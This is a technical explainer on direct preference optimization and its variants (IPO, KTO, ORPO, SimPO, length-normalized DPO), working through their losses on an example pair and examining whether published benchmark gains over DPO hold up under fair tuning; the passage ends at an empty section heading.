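# Comparing DPO Variants: How to Benchmark Them Fairly and Whether Their Reported Gains Hold Up

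## DPO and the variants that set out to improve it

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers with a high predicted reward. DPO needs neither the reward model nor reinforcement learning. It uses ordinary training on a fixed dataset to minimize a single loss function, which measures how badly the model does on each example.

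DPO spread once practitioners had worked out suitable data for it and found that it needs surprisingly small update steps. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists Zephyr-beta (October 2023), Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or one of its variants. The variants change the loss but still train offline, on a fixed set of preference data. Researchers have published dozens, and four of the best known, IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO, appeared within about a year of DPO.

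### Two stages of training

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The pretrained model can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant, so they next train it to imitate good responses to prompts, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). DPO and its variants are competing methods for the stage after that, preference training.

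Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) give a typical example in *SimPO*. They ran SFT on the pretrained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B models with UltraChat-200k, a public set of chat dialogues, and then ran preference training on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset used in most of the papers below.

Preference training uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. In the original DPO recipe, the SFT model writes both responses and human labelers pick the better one. This is slow and costly, so people often reuse public pairs or have another model pick. For some of their runs, Meng and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt from the model they were about to train, scored them with a ranking model, and kept the top one as chosen and the bottom one as rejected.

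DPO also needs a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model from the start of preference training, normally the SFT model. It is used to measure how far the trained model has moved. Without a reference to keep it close, the trained model can drift into giving the same few high-scoring answers to everything. If the public preference pairs came from someone else's SFT model and that model is not available, Rafailov and colleagues recommend making a substitute by first training on the chosen responses alone.

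### The DPO loss, with one pair worked through

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response, namely the product of the probabilities of its tokens. These products are minuscule, so everyone works with their logarithms, which are negative numbers that add up token by token. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, let $r(y)$ be the change in log-probability since the start of preference training:

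$$r(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. A positive $r$ means that the response has become more likely. With $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the DPO loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_w) - r(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

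The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Beta is a hyperparameter, a setting chosen before training, like the learning rate (the size of each update) and the number of epochs (passes through the data).

The formula comes from the RLHF objective, which is to maximize reward minus $\beta$ times the drift from the reference model. This problem has an exact solution, which lets us write the reward of any response in terms of $\beta\,r(y)$. Rafailov and colleagues put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards, so the one intractable term cancels out.

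Take an invented pair, partway through training with beta at 0.1:

| | Tokens | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, trained model | Change, $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 50 | −120 | −115 | +5 |
| Rejected | 60 | −100 | −108 | −8 |

At the start the two models are identical, so both changes are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Now the gap is 5 − (−8) = 13. Multiplied by beta, that gives 1.3, so $\sigma(1.3)$ is 0.786 and the loss has fallen to 0.241. The next update will again raise the chosen response's probability and lower the rejected one's, but less strongly, because the weight on this pair has fallen from 0.5 to $\sigma(-1.3)$, or 0.214. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting important because a naive version without it could make the model degenerate.

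DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two changes. Changes of −2 and −15 would produce the same loss as +5 and −8, even though the chosen response would have become less likely. The loss can also be low when the model still ranks the pair incorrectly. The trained model in the table already has a low loss, but it gives the rejected response the higher probability (−108 against −115) because the reference model started out favoring that response by 20.

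### Changing the target or the data: IPO and KTO

The DPO loss keeps widening the gap, because the weight shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, October 2023) proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) to address this. Suppose labelers always prefer answer A to answer B. The Bradley–Terry model can express certainty only through an infinite difference in reward, so the best possible DPO solution gives B a probability of zero whatever the value of beta, and beta no longer keeps the model close to the reference model. Real preferences are rarely that clear-cut, but a preference that 80% of people share can easily look unanimous when each pair has only one or a few verdicts.

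IPO replaces the open-ended push with a fixed target:

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(r(y_w) - r(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With beta at 0.1, the target gap is 5. The pair above has a gap of 13, so its IPO loss is (13 − 5)² = 64, and the next update would narrow the gap, whereas DPO would keep widening it. A larger beta lowers the target and keeps the model closer to its starting point.

Azar and colleagues supported their argument with a proof and some toy experiments. The experiments involved a choice among three or four abstract actions, with ten random starts per setting. When one action won every comparison, DPO drove its probability to 1 at every regularization strength they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference when regularization was strong. They left language models to future work. Their results therefore establish that DPO can overfit in this way, but provide little evidence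 of how much this matters in a model with billions of parameters trained in a single pass through the data.

The fixed target can be too small to reverse the reference model's preference. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if the reference model favors the rejected response by more than the target gap, that response stays ahead even when the IPO loss is zero. In the worked pair, the reference favors the rejected response by 20 and IPO at this beta would correct it by 5, so the rejected response would finish 15 ahead.

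The notation also varies, which matters when checking an implementation. Azar and colleagues write tau where most others write beta. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) multiplies the gap by beta and sets the target to 1/2, which gives the same loss up to a constant factor. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, print that target as 1, which doubles the gap the loss aims for and does not match the original.

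Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) starts from a different dissatisfaction, with the data. Pairs are scarce, whereas a plain record of whether an answer was good or bad (a thumbs up, say) is cheap and plentiful. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, therefore built a loss for single responses, each with a label of desirable or undesirable. They borrowed its shape from prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses relative to some reference point:

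$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big[1 - \sigma(\beta\,(r(y) - z_0))\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\big[1 - \sigma(\beta\,(z_0 - r(y)))\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

The reference point $z_0$ represents how far the model has drifted overall from the reference model. Measuring this properly would require constantly sampling new responses, so the implementation estimates it. It pairs each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, averages the changes in log-probability, and sets a negative result to zero. Including $z_0$ keeps the model from improving the loss on desirable answers just by making all sorts of text more likely, because $z_0$ would then rise along with $r$.

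If $z_0$ is 2, beta is 0.1 and both lambdas are at their default of 1, the chosen response in the worked pair, treated as a desirable example, has a loss of 1 − σ(0.3) = 0.426. The rejected response, treated as an undesirable example, has a loss of 1 − σ(1.0) = 0.269. KTO is a pointwise loss, meaning that it pushes each response's score separately, so the two responses need not share a prompt. Existing datasets of pairs still work, since $n$ pairs can be split into $2n$ labelled responses. The lambdas can compensate for imbalanced data. With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues advise setting $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15 and leaving $\lambda_U$ at 1.

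In KTO, a response with an extremely high or low score contributes almost nothing to the update. This protects the model from mislabelled examples, but Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that it may also stop the model from learning examples that are hard but correctly labelled. They also report that KTO can do without the SFT stage when the pretrained model is good enough. Their Llama models of 13 and 30 billion parameters did about as well with KTO alone as with SFT first, whereas models trained with DPO without SFT tended to ramble and invent whole conversations.

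### Scoring by the average token: SimPO, ORPO and length-normalized DPO

DPO scores a response by its log-probability relative to the reference model. The finished model generates text without the reference model, guided roughly by the average log-probability per token. Meng and colleagues measured this mismatch and found that, among the training pairs their DPO model ranked correctly by DPO's score, almost half had a higher average log-probability for the rejected response.

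Their method, simple preference optimization (SimPO), uses that average as the score directly. Write $a(y)$ for the log-probability of a response under the trained model divided by its number of tokens, an operation known as length normalization. Then

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,a(y_w) - \beta\,a(y_l) - \gamma\big)$$

Gamma is the target margin, the amount by which the chosen response's score should exceed the rejected one's. Unlike IPO, SimPO doesn't penalize overshooting the target. In the worked pair, the chosen response averages −115/50 = −2.3 per token and the rejected one −108/60 = −1.8. With beta at 2 and gamma at 1, the number inside $\sigma$ is −4.6 + 3.6 − 1 = −2, and the loss is 2.13. So the same model gets this pair mostly right by DPO's measure (a loss of 0.241) but badly wrong by SimPO's.

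The division by length matters because a response's total log-probability falls as tokens are added. Without the division, the loss has to inflate the probabilities of long chosen responses to rank them first. When Meng and colleagues removed it, their models began to produce long, repetitive text.

SimPO has no reference model, and so no explicit constraint keeping the model near its starting point. Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate and varied data to do this instead. They saw no collapse in properly tuned runs, though they grant that in principle a model could reach a low loss and still degenerate. Dropping the reference model also cut run time by about 20% and memory use by about 10% compared with a standard DPO implementation, but the saving depends on how the DPO code is written. The reference model never changes, so the code can compute that model's log-probabilities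 once and store them, as Lambert and colleagues (2024) did for their DPO runs in *Tulu 3*, an openly documented recipe for training language models.

Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) goes further and merges the two stages. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, began with an observation about SFT. They trained a small model, OPT-350M, only on the chosen responses from a preference dataset and tracked the rejected ones as well. Both became more likely together. Imitation teaches the general style of an answer and carries no penalty for the bad version of it, so they added a penalty to the SFT loss:

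$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = -a(y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{p(y)}{1 - p(y)}, \quad p(y) = e^{a(y)}$$

In the ORPO loss, the term $-a(y_w)$ is ordinary SFT on the chosen response. The preference term compares the odds of the two responses, and lambda sets its weight. For the worked pair, the SFT term is 2.3. The typical token probabilities $p$ are 0.100 and 0.165, the log of the odds ratio is −0.575, and the preference term is 1.02 before weighting. Hong and colleagues used a lambda of 0.1 for Mistral-7B, 0.2 for Llama-2 and 0.25 for Phi-2. At 0.1, the total loss is 2.40. The preference term supplies about 4% of that, so the loss is mostly SFT, at least by value.

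ORPO's main claimed advantage is that it can start from a pretrained model, with no separate SFT stage. Meng and colleagues got better results when they started it from an SFT model, and they used those results in their comparison. This choice raised ORPO's score, but it means their tables don't test the one-stage method that was originally proposed.

Length-normalized DPO is a hybrid that matters more in practice than its low profile suggests. It keeps DPO's reference model and divides each change in log-probability by the length of the response:

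$$L_{\text{LN-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\,r(y_w) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\,r(y_l)\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Division by length makes the scores far smaller, so beta has to be far larger. At 0.1 the worked pair has a loss of 0.68, barely below its starting value. At 5 the loss is 0.27, close to plain DPO's. Meng and colleagues added this version in an appendix after other researchers had asked whether SimPO's ingredients would also help DPO. The normalization helped a great deal in a setting where the preference data had a strong length bias, and did not help where chosen and rejected responses were of similar length. Lambert and colleagues then picked length-normalized DPO with a beta of 5 for their final models, and later work such as *Fixing It in Post* (2025), a study of training datasets, took over both the loss and the value.

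The table lists what each method needs. The DPO and IPO values are the ranges Meng and colleagues searched, the length-normalized DPO value comes from Lambert and colleagues, and the rest are values each method's inventors used or recommended.

| Method | Needs pairs? | Needs a reference model? | Needs a separate SFT stage? | Hyperparameters in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | beta, 0.01 to 0.1 |
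| Length-normalized DPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | beta, 5 |
| IPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | beta (tau in the original), 0.01 to 1 |
| KTO | No, single responses labelled good or bad | Yes | Usually; a strong pretrained model can go without | beta, 0.01 to 0.5; two lambdas, 1 by default |
| SimPO | Yes | No | Yes | beta, 2 to 2.5; gamma, 0.3 to 1.6 (in one later setting, 10 and 3) |
| ORPO | Yes | No | No | lambda, 0.1 to 0.25 |

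### What a comparison is made of

Finding out which of these losses is best requires training models with each and scoring the results. The scores can also depend on the hyperparameters and on the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the data. A sweep tests the effect of hyperparameters by training many times with different values. Lambert and colleagues ran a small one with six versions of length-normalized DPO that differed only in learning rate, beta and number of epochs, and the average benchmark scores ranged from 46.8 to 57.3.

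Much of this literature scores models with a judge model, a language model that decides which of two responses is better. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers a model's response to that of a fixed opponent. AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 prompts, uses GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and opponent. Papers usually report both its raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which is meant to offset the advantage of longer answers.

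Meng and colleagues report that SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. Lambert and colleagues tested SimPO, also on UltraFeedback, with two combinations of beta and gamma that Meng and colleagues had used. It scored 51.8 and 52.9 on their average of benchmarks. Plain DPO scored 55.2, and the SFT model that all of these runs started from scored 55.7, so SimPO made the model worse on this measure.

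Neither group necessarily made a mistake. They started from different models, scored them on different tests, and put different amounts of effort into tuning, and any of these differences could have determined the ranking. When a paper reports that its variant beats DPO, the result may therefore not hold with other models, tests, or tuning.

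## What the variant papers claimed, and how far the methods differ

Testing the claim that SimPO beats DPO by up to 6.4 points requires knowing the starting model, the preference data, the settings of the baseline (the method that the new one has to beat) and the measure. In this case the model is Mistral-7B after SFT on UltraChat, the data is UltraFeedback, the baseline is the best DPO run from a small sweep, and the measure is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO papers differ on these points, so their claims have less in common than the phrase "outperforms DPO" suggests.

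### IPO, KTO and ORPO against DPO

Azar and colleagues claimed that DPO overfits when preferences look unanimous, not that IPO produces better chat models. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) attributes the overfitting to DPO's removal of the separate reward model, which is a source of regularization in RLHF. The toy experiments included DPO at several regularization strengths, which is a fair baseline for that claim. On real language models, Meng and colleagues found IPO 3.3 to 6.5 points behind DPO on length-controlled win rate in all four of their setups. This doesn't refute the overfitting argument, but it is evidence against IPO as a general replacement for DPO.

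Ethayarajh and colleagues made a much broader claim for KTO, reporting that it matches or exceeds DPO in models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, on the same preference data split into single responses. They trained seven models from the Pythia and Llama families on a mix of three public datasets, and had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with the answers that SFT would have used as targets. In this experiment, the two methods performed about equally when they followed SFT, as they usually do in practice. KTO was significantly better only when both methods were used without SFT, and only on the Llama models with 7 and 30 billion parameters. DPO performs poorly without SFT. The Pythia models showed no significant difference.

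The KTO paper also reports a large gain within the usual pipeline. Two models were trained from the SFT version of Zephyr for one epoch on UltraFeedback, one with DPO and one with KTO. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the DPO model scored 40.0 and the KTO model 53.5. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the DPO model scored 44.1 and the KTO model 52.6. Their scores on tests of general knowledge and coding differed by less than a point.

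For most of these experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues ran every method at DPO's default learning rate. This probably held KTO back, since they say its best rate is usually 2 to 10 times higher. For the Zephyr experiment, however, they list results for seven combinations of KTO's beta and lambda but only one DPO score. KTO's GSM8K score ranged from 43.0 to 54.0 across the seven and was always above DPO's, so KTO's advantage doesn't depend on which of them is used. A better DPO setting might still have narrowed the gap.

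Meng and colleagues later trained models with both methods in a very similar Mistral setup. KTO was again far ahead on GSM8K (38.5 against 21.8) but behind on AlpacaEval 2 (13.1 against 15.1), so the better method depended on the benchmark. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves conclude that no single loss of this kind is best everywhere.

Hong and colleagues argued for ORPO largely because it needs only one training stage. Rival groups started it from SFT models, which removed that advantage. Meng and colleagues found that it trailed DPO on length-controlled win rate in all four setups, by 0.4 to 11.8 points. Ethayarajh and colleagues ran it with lambda at 0.1 and got a mixed result, with ORPO 3.5 points below DPO on GSM8K and 3.4 points above it on BIG-Bench Hard.

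### SimPO and the experimental template

Meng and colleagues tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each in a Base and an Instruct setup. In the Base setups, they did the SFT themselves on UltraChat and used UltraFeedback's existing preference pairs, so anyone can inspect every step. In the Instruct setups, they started from the chat models that Mistral and Meta had released and built new pairs by sampling those models' responses to UltraFeedback prompts. The Instruct models are stronger, but their earlier training is undisclosed and may already have included RLHF.

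They used three chat benchmarks. Arena-Hard has 500 mostly technical queries, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and an older GPT-4 as the opponent, and does not adjust for length. MT-Bench has 80 questions that a judge model grades from 1 to 10, and it barely separated the methods: with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO and SimPO were level in all four setups. The other two benchmarks gave these results, all in percent:

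| Setup | Starting model, length-controlled | DPO, length-controlled | SimPO, length-controlled | DPO, raw | SimPO, raw | DPO, Arena-Hard | SimPO, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base | 8.4 | 15.1 | 21.5 | 12.5 | 20.8 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| Mistral Instruct | 17.1 | 26.8 | 32.1 | 24.9 | 34.8 | 16.3 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3 Base | 6.2 | 18.2 | 22.0 | 15.5 | 20.3 | 15.9 | 23.4 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 26.0 | 40.3 | 44.7 | 37.9 | 40.5 | 32.6 | 33.8 |

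SimPO wins every comparison in the table. The two maximum gains quoted in the abstract come from different models, 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 from Mistral Base and 7.5 points on Arena-Hard from Llama 3 Base. The smallest gains are 3.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.2 on Arena-Hard. The 1.2-point gain is for Llama 3 Instruct, the strongest of the four models, where the 95% confidence intervals for DPO and SimPO overlap heavily. In every row, DPO improves length-controlled win rate over the starting model by more than SimPO improves it over DPO.

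Meng and colleagues write that earlier work may have underestimated how much hyperparameters matter, which may have produced weak baselines. They tried four learning rates for every method, from 3e-7 to 1e-6. They also tried three values of beta for DPO, and two of beta and six of gamma for SimPO. If they ran every combination, they did 12 DPO runs and 48 SimPO runs per setup. At least one choice favored DPO. For Llama 3 Base, they picked the sampling temperature, which controls how random the generated text is, by testing five values on a DPO model, and then used it for all methods.

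With baselines tuned this way, they found that many variants had no advantage over plain DPO. Of the seven variants in their table besides SimPO, only R-DPO, which adds a term for response length to the DPO loss, ever beat DPO on length-controlled win rate, and it did so in three of the four setups. IPO, KTO and ORPO were among the six that never did. The KTO result is somewhat suspect, because the search stopped at a learning rate of 1e-6 and Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend 5e-6 for models of this size. The search may therefore have missed the range where KTO works.

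In July 2024 Meng and colleagues repeated the Llama 3 Instruct setup, using a better model, ArmoRM, to rank the sampled responses. DPO's length-controlled win rate rose from 40.3 to 48.2. Changing only how the pairs were labelled therefore added 7.9 points, more than switching from DPO to SimPO added to the length-controlled win rate in any setup in their original table. SimPO's rate rose to 53.7, with a beta of 10 and a gamma of 3, both far outside the range they had first searched. The two methods now tied on raw win rate at 47.5, and SimPO led by 1.3 points on Arena-Hard. Meng and colleagues concluded that the choice of algorithm matters less when the starting model and the data are good.

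SimPO's best-known result is a length-controlled win rate of 72.4% with Google's Gemma 2 9B. The paper's leaderboard table lists it beside 51.1%, the Gemma model's score before SimPO training, so the difference is easy to misread as a margin over DPO.

Later papers reused the starting models, data and benchmarks, and sometimes the trained models. *InSPO* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2025) proposed showing the model the competing response during training. It followed SimPO's data recipe and used the SimPO project's released models as baselines. Those baselines were trained for one epoch, but InSPO's own models were trained for three.

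### Seven components and one more variant

Once a claim is stated, the next question is whether the two losses differ enough to need separate tests. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) sorted the changes that more than ten variants make to DPO into seven components, then added these to DPO one at a time. All runs started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, used preference pairs built by the SimPO recipe with ArmoRM, and lasted three epochs unless stated otherwise.

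The table gives the average change across four AlpacaEval 2 scores: the raw and length-controlled win rates, each judged by GPT-4 Turbo and by Llama 3 70B. In the last column, the baseline is DPO with length normalization.

| Component | What it changes | Variants that use it | Added to DPO | Added to length-normalized DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length normalization | Divides each response's score by its length | SimPO, ORPO | +1.76 | |
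| Reference policy | Drops or replaces the reference model; the version tested is a mixture | SimPO, ORPO | +0.04 | +1.59 |
| Contextual scaling | Gives more weight to pairs whose text the reference model finds predictable | MallowsPO | +0.16 | +0.35 |
| Rejection sampling | Selects training responses to resemble those of a better model | RSO | +0.09 | −0.93 |
| Margin | Subtracts an amount from the gap between the two scores | SimPO, ODPO | −0.74 | −0.51 |
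| Link function | Replaces the function that turns the gap into a loss | IPO | −1.71 | |
| SFT loss | Adds imitation of the chosen response | ORPO, CPO | | −2.26 |

(For the link function, Zhao and colleagues print an average of −1.21, but the four changes they list average −1.71.)

Zhao and colleagues count four components as effective. Their own method, RainbowPO, uses three of them: length normalization, a mixed reference policy and contextual scaling. The fourth appears to be rejection sampling, which helped plain DPO slightly but hurt the length-normalized version. Only length normalization made a noticeable difference by itself. The other three gains over plain DPO are each below 0.2 points, which is less than the uncertainty reported for a single win rate (about 0.8 points length-controlled and 1.5 raw). The mixed reference policy did help when combined with length normalization, so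 testing components one at a time can miss a useful combination.

*RainbowPO*, which also proposes a variant, reports that its method raises the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 22.92% to 51.66%. The lower number is the model's score before any preference training. After further tuning and three epochs of training, DPO scored 43.65% and SimPO scored 48.40%, so RainbowPO's gain was 8.0 points over DPO and 3.3 over SimPO, on one model and one benchmark. With one epoch, RainbowPO and SimPO were about level, at 48.08% and 47.96%. Meng and colleagues report a score of 26.0% for the model before preference training on the same benchmark, 3 points above the figure in *RainbowPO*.

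Ordinary training settings account for a good part of these differences. One of the steps that led to 51.66 was adjusting the warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate climbs from zero. DPO scored 41.88 in the component experiments and 43.65 as the tuned baseline, and the listed settings of the two runs differ only in the warm-up. Adjusting the warm-up therefore raised DPO's score as much as length normalization raised scores on average. SimPO's lead over DPO also shrank from 10 points after one epoch to 4.8 after three epochs and the extra tuning, because DPO kept improving and SimPO hardly did. Some of the gain that Li and colleagues report over one-epoch baselines may therefore come from their two additional epochs.

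### SimPO's margin as a reference model

The margin clearly helps SimPO but, puzzlingly, not DPO. When Meng and colleagues set SimPO's margin, gamma, to zero, the length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5 to 16.8 in Mistral Base and from 32.1 to 30.9 in Mistral Instruct. When they added a margin to DPO, the win rate barely changed in the first setup (15.1 to 15.2) and fell by 3.8 points in the second. Zhao and colleagues found that DPO's score fell steadily as they raised the margin. Their component table also includes a DPO run with a margin, but its gamma is only 0.001, so the steady decline is better evidence than that run's −0.74.

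A rearrangement of the loss suggests why. Let $a_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be a response's average log-probability per token under the reference model, as $a(y)$ is under the trained model. The length-normalized DPO loss is then

$$L_{\text{LN-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[a(y_w) - a(y_l)] - \gamma_{\text{pair}}\big), \qquad \gamma_{\text{pair}} = \beta\,[a_{\text{ref}}(y_w) - a_{\text{ref}}(y_l)]$$

This is the SimPO loss, except that the reference model determines gamma separately for each pair, rather than one value applying to the whole dataset. If the reference model already favors the chosen response, the margin is positive and the trained model has to favor that response by more. If the reference model favors the rejected response, the margin is negative and the trained model only has to favor the rejected response by less than the reference model does.

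The pair from the previous section is of the second kind. Its reference averages are −120/50 = −2.4 for the chosen response and −100/60 = −1.67 for the rejected one. With beta at 5, the margin is 5 × (−2.4 + 1.67) = −3.67. The trained model's averages are −2.3 and −1.8, so the scaled gap is −2.5. Subtracting the margin leaves +1.17 inside $\sigma$ and a loss of 0.27, the same as we found earlier for length-normalized DPO. A SimPO loss with the same beta and a fixed gamma of 1 would have −3.5 inside $\sigma$ and a loss of 3.53. SimPO would therefore push the model much harder on this pair than length-normalized DPO, under which the pair is already mostly learned.

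Plain DPO has the same kind of per-pair margin, without the division by length, so an added constant adds to an existing margin. Zhao and colleagues conversely interpret SimPO's gamma as a stand-in for an imaginary reference model that favors the chosen response by the same amount per token in every pair. The algebra works for any gamma, so it can't by itself show that this is why SimPO works, but the interpretation does fit the finding that a margin helps only when there is no reference model. IPO is a partial exception because it combines a margin with a reference model by design. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* shows by a similar rearrangement that IPO's target is the reference model's own gap plus a constant.

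This reading also suggests a compromise between the two margins, which is the mixed reference policy in the table:

$$L_{\text{mix}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[a(y_w) - a(y_l)] - \alpha\,\gamma_{\text{pair}} - (1-\alpha)\,\gamma\big)$$

Setting alpha to 0 gives SimPO, and setting it to 1 gives length-normalized DPO. Zhao and colleagues first tuned gamma with alpha at 0, then tuned alpha and chose 0.25. They report that this mixture beats both methods, though its advantage over SimPO is small. With the same beta, gamma, learning rate and warm-up, the mixture scored 48.52 on length-controlled win rate, compared with 48.40 for SimPO, and 45.88 on raw win rate, compared with 44.57.

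Two losses this similar can still produce quite different models. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, length-normalized DPO scored half a point below SimPO in Mistral Base (21.0 against 21.5) but more than 10 points below it in Mistral Instruct (21.7 against 32.1). It isn't clear how much of the second gap comes from the margin and how much from the settings.

### When two losses count as the same

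Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, turned this sort of rearrangement into a general procedure. It starts from the gap between two responses' scores and treats each method as a series of operations on that gap: adding a term, multiplying by a weight, or applying a function. The operations collapse into one standard form, which Gaikwad calls canonical, if they meet three conditions:

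- Each added term is a difference between two scores, one per response.
- The weight depends only on the prompt, so all pairs for the same prompt get the same weight.
- The function is strictly monotone, meaning that it always rises or always falls as the gap grows.

Two methods with the same canonical form are equivalent. If a method breaks a condition, the procedure returns a counterexample, such as two pairs that share a prompt but have different weights.

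Of the 33 methods Gaikwad analyzed, 25 reduced to 14 canonical forms. The largest group has ten members: DPO, SPPO, Nash-MD, INPO, DNO, APO, RSO, XPO, cDPO and rDPO. Several of them come from game theory. SPPO, for instance, was derived from a game in which two copies of a model compete, but its gap simplifies to the same expression as DPO's. SimPO and ORPO form a second group. IPO shares its form only with its online version, IPO-MD. KTO has no canonical form, because the weight on a response depends on whether it lies above or below the reference point, so two pairs with the same prompt can receive different weights. The other seven methods without a canonical form are mostly forms of reinforcement learning.

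Methods that are equivalent under this classification can still differ in where their training data comes from. RSO has DPO's loss but trains on responses selected by rejection sampling, which is why Zhao and colleagues list rejection sampling as a separate component. IPO's place in the classification is also doubtful. Gaikwad lists it as meeting the monotone condition, but its squared loss falls until the gap reaches the target and then rises again.

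The pairing of SimPO with ORPO is the most misleading entry for anyone choosing a method. ORPO's preference term really is close to SimPO's. Zhao and colleagues show that when the two responses have similar average probabilities, the log of the odds ratio is approximately

$$\frac{1}{1 - p(y_l)}\,\big[a(y_w) - a(y_l)\big]$$

For the worked pair, this gives 1.20 × (−0.5) = −0.60, compared with an exact value of −0.575. So the preference term behaves like SimPO with a beta of about 1.2 and no margin. But ORPO also includes an SFT term, which supplied about 96% of the loss in the worked example. Gaikwad's description omits this term. After training Llama 3 8B Instruct for one epoch, Zhao and colleagues measured length-controlled win rates of 22.91% for ORPO and 47.96% for SimPO.

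Even losses that are equivalent in the full sense can score differently, because equivalence only means that they have the same optimal model given unlimited data and training. An actual run makes one to three passes through a fixed dataset and stops whether or not it has converged. Gaikwad notes that gradient sizes, speed of convergence and sensitivity to outliers can all differ between equivalent methods. Default settings widen the difference, because authors usually choose them for their own version of the formula. For example, the version of IPO in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* equals the original multiplied by beta squared, so with beta at 0.1 every gradient is a hundred times smaller. Under plain gradient descent, a learning rate that suits the original would barely change a model trained with this version. The Adam optimizer, which most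 of these experiments use, rescales its updates and would cancel most of that factor.

Adam does not cancel out a difference in beta, because beta also determines how soon the gradient from a pair shrinks as the model learns it. If the length-normalized loss were used with DPO's usual beta of 0.1, the gradient would barely shrink on pairs the model had already learned.

The learning rate can matter more than the choice of loss. Meng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with SimPO at three learning rates, the last of them the one behind the 53.7 above:

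| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.0 | 78.5 |
| 4e-7 | 38.8 | 77.9 |
| 5e-7 | 44.6 | 77.0 |
| 1e-6 | 53.7 | 57.4 |

AlpacaEval 2 scores vary by 14.9 points across the three learning rates, and SimPO led DPO by 5.5 points in this setup. At either of the lower rates, SimPO would have scored below the 48.2 reported for DPO. The highest rate also lowered the model's GSM8K score by 21 points.

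It therefore makes little sense to compare DPO, length-normalized DPO and SimPO as three unrelated methods, each at its published defaults. The last two are settings of a single loss, and a sweep over alpha, beta, gamma and the learning rate covers both. Plain DPO differs from that loss only in not dividing by length. KTO needs separate runs, because no setting of DPO reproduces its weights. For ORPO, a useful additional run is SimPO with an SFT term. When Meng and colleagues added this term on Llama 3 8B Instruct, the length-controlled win rate fell from 53.7% to 41.4%, close to the 38.1% they had measured for ORPO.

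## Putting every method through the same training pipeline

A benchmark score depends on every training step, so a difference can be credited to the loss only if the rest of the pipeline matches: the starting model, the SFT stage, the preference pairs, the number of epochs, the optimizer and its schedule, and the code that computes log-probabilities. If the pairs are sampled from the starting model, generating them once and using the same file for every loss is safest. Learning rate and beta are exceptions because each loss needs its own best values, so a fair comparison requires equal tuning effort for each loss.

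Comparing whole recipes is also reasonable, but it tests the full training procedure rather than the loss alone. Hong and colleagues proposed ORPO as a one-stage replacement for SFT plus preference training, so someone choosing a recipe should compare one-stage ORPO with SFT followed by DPO, at equal total training. Testing whether ORPO's preference term is better than DPO's loss means applying both to the same SFT model.

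### How much the SFT stage matters

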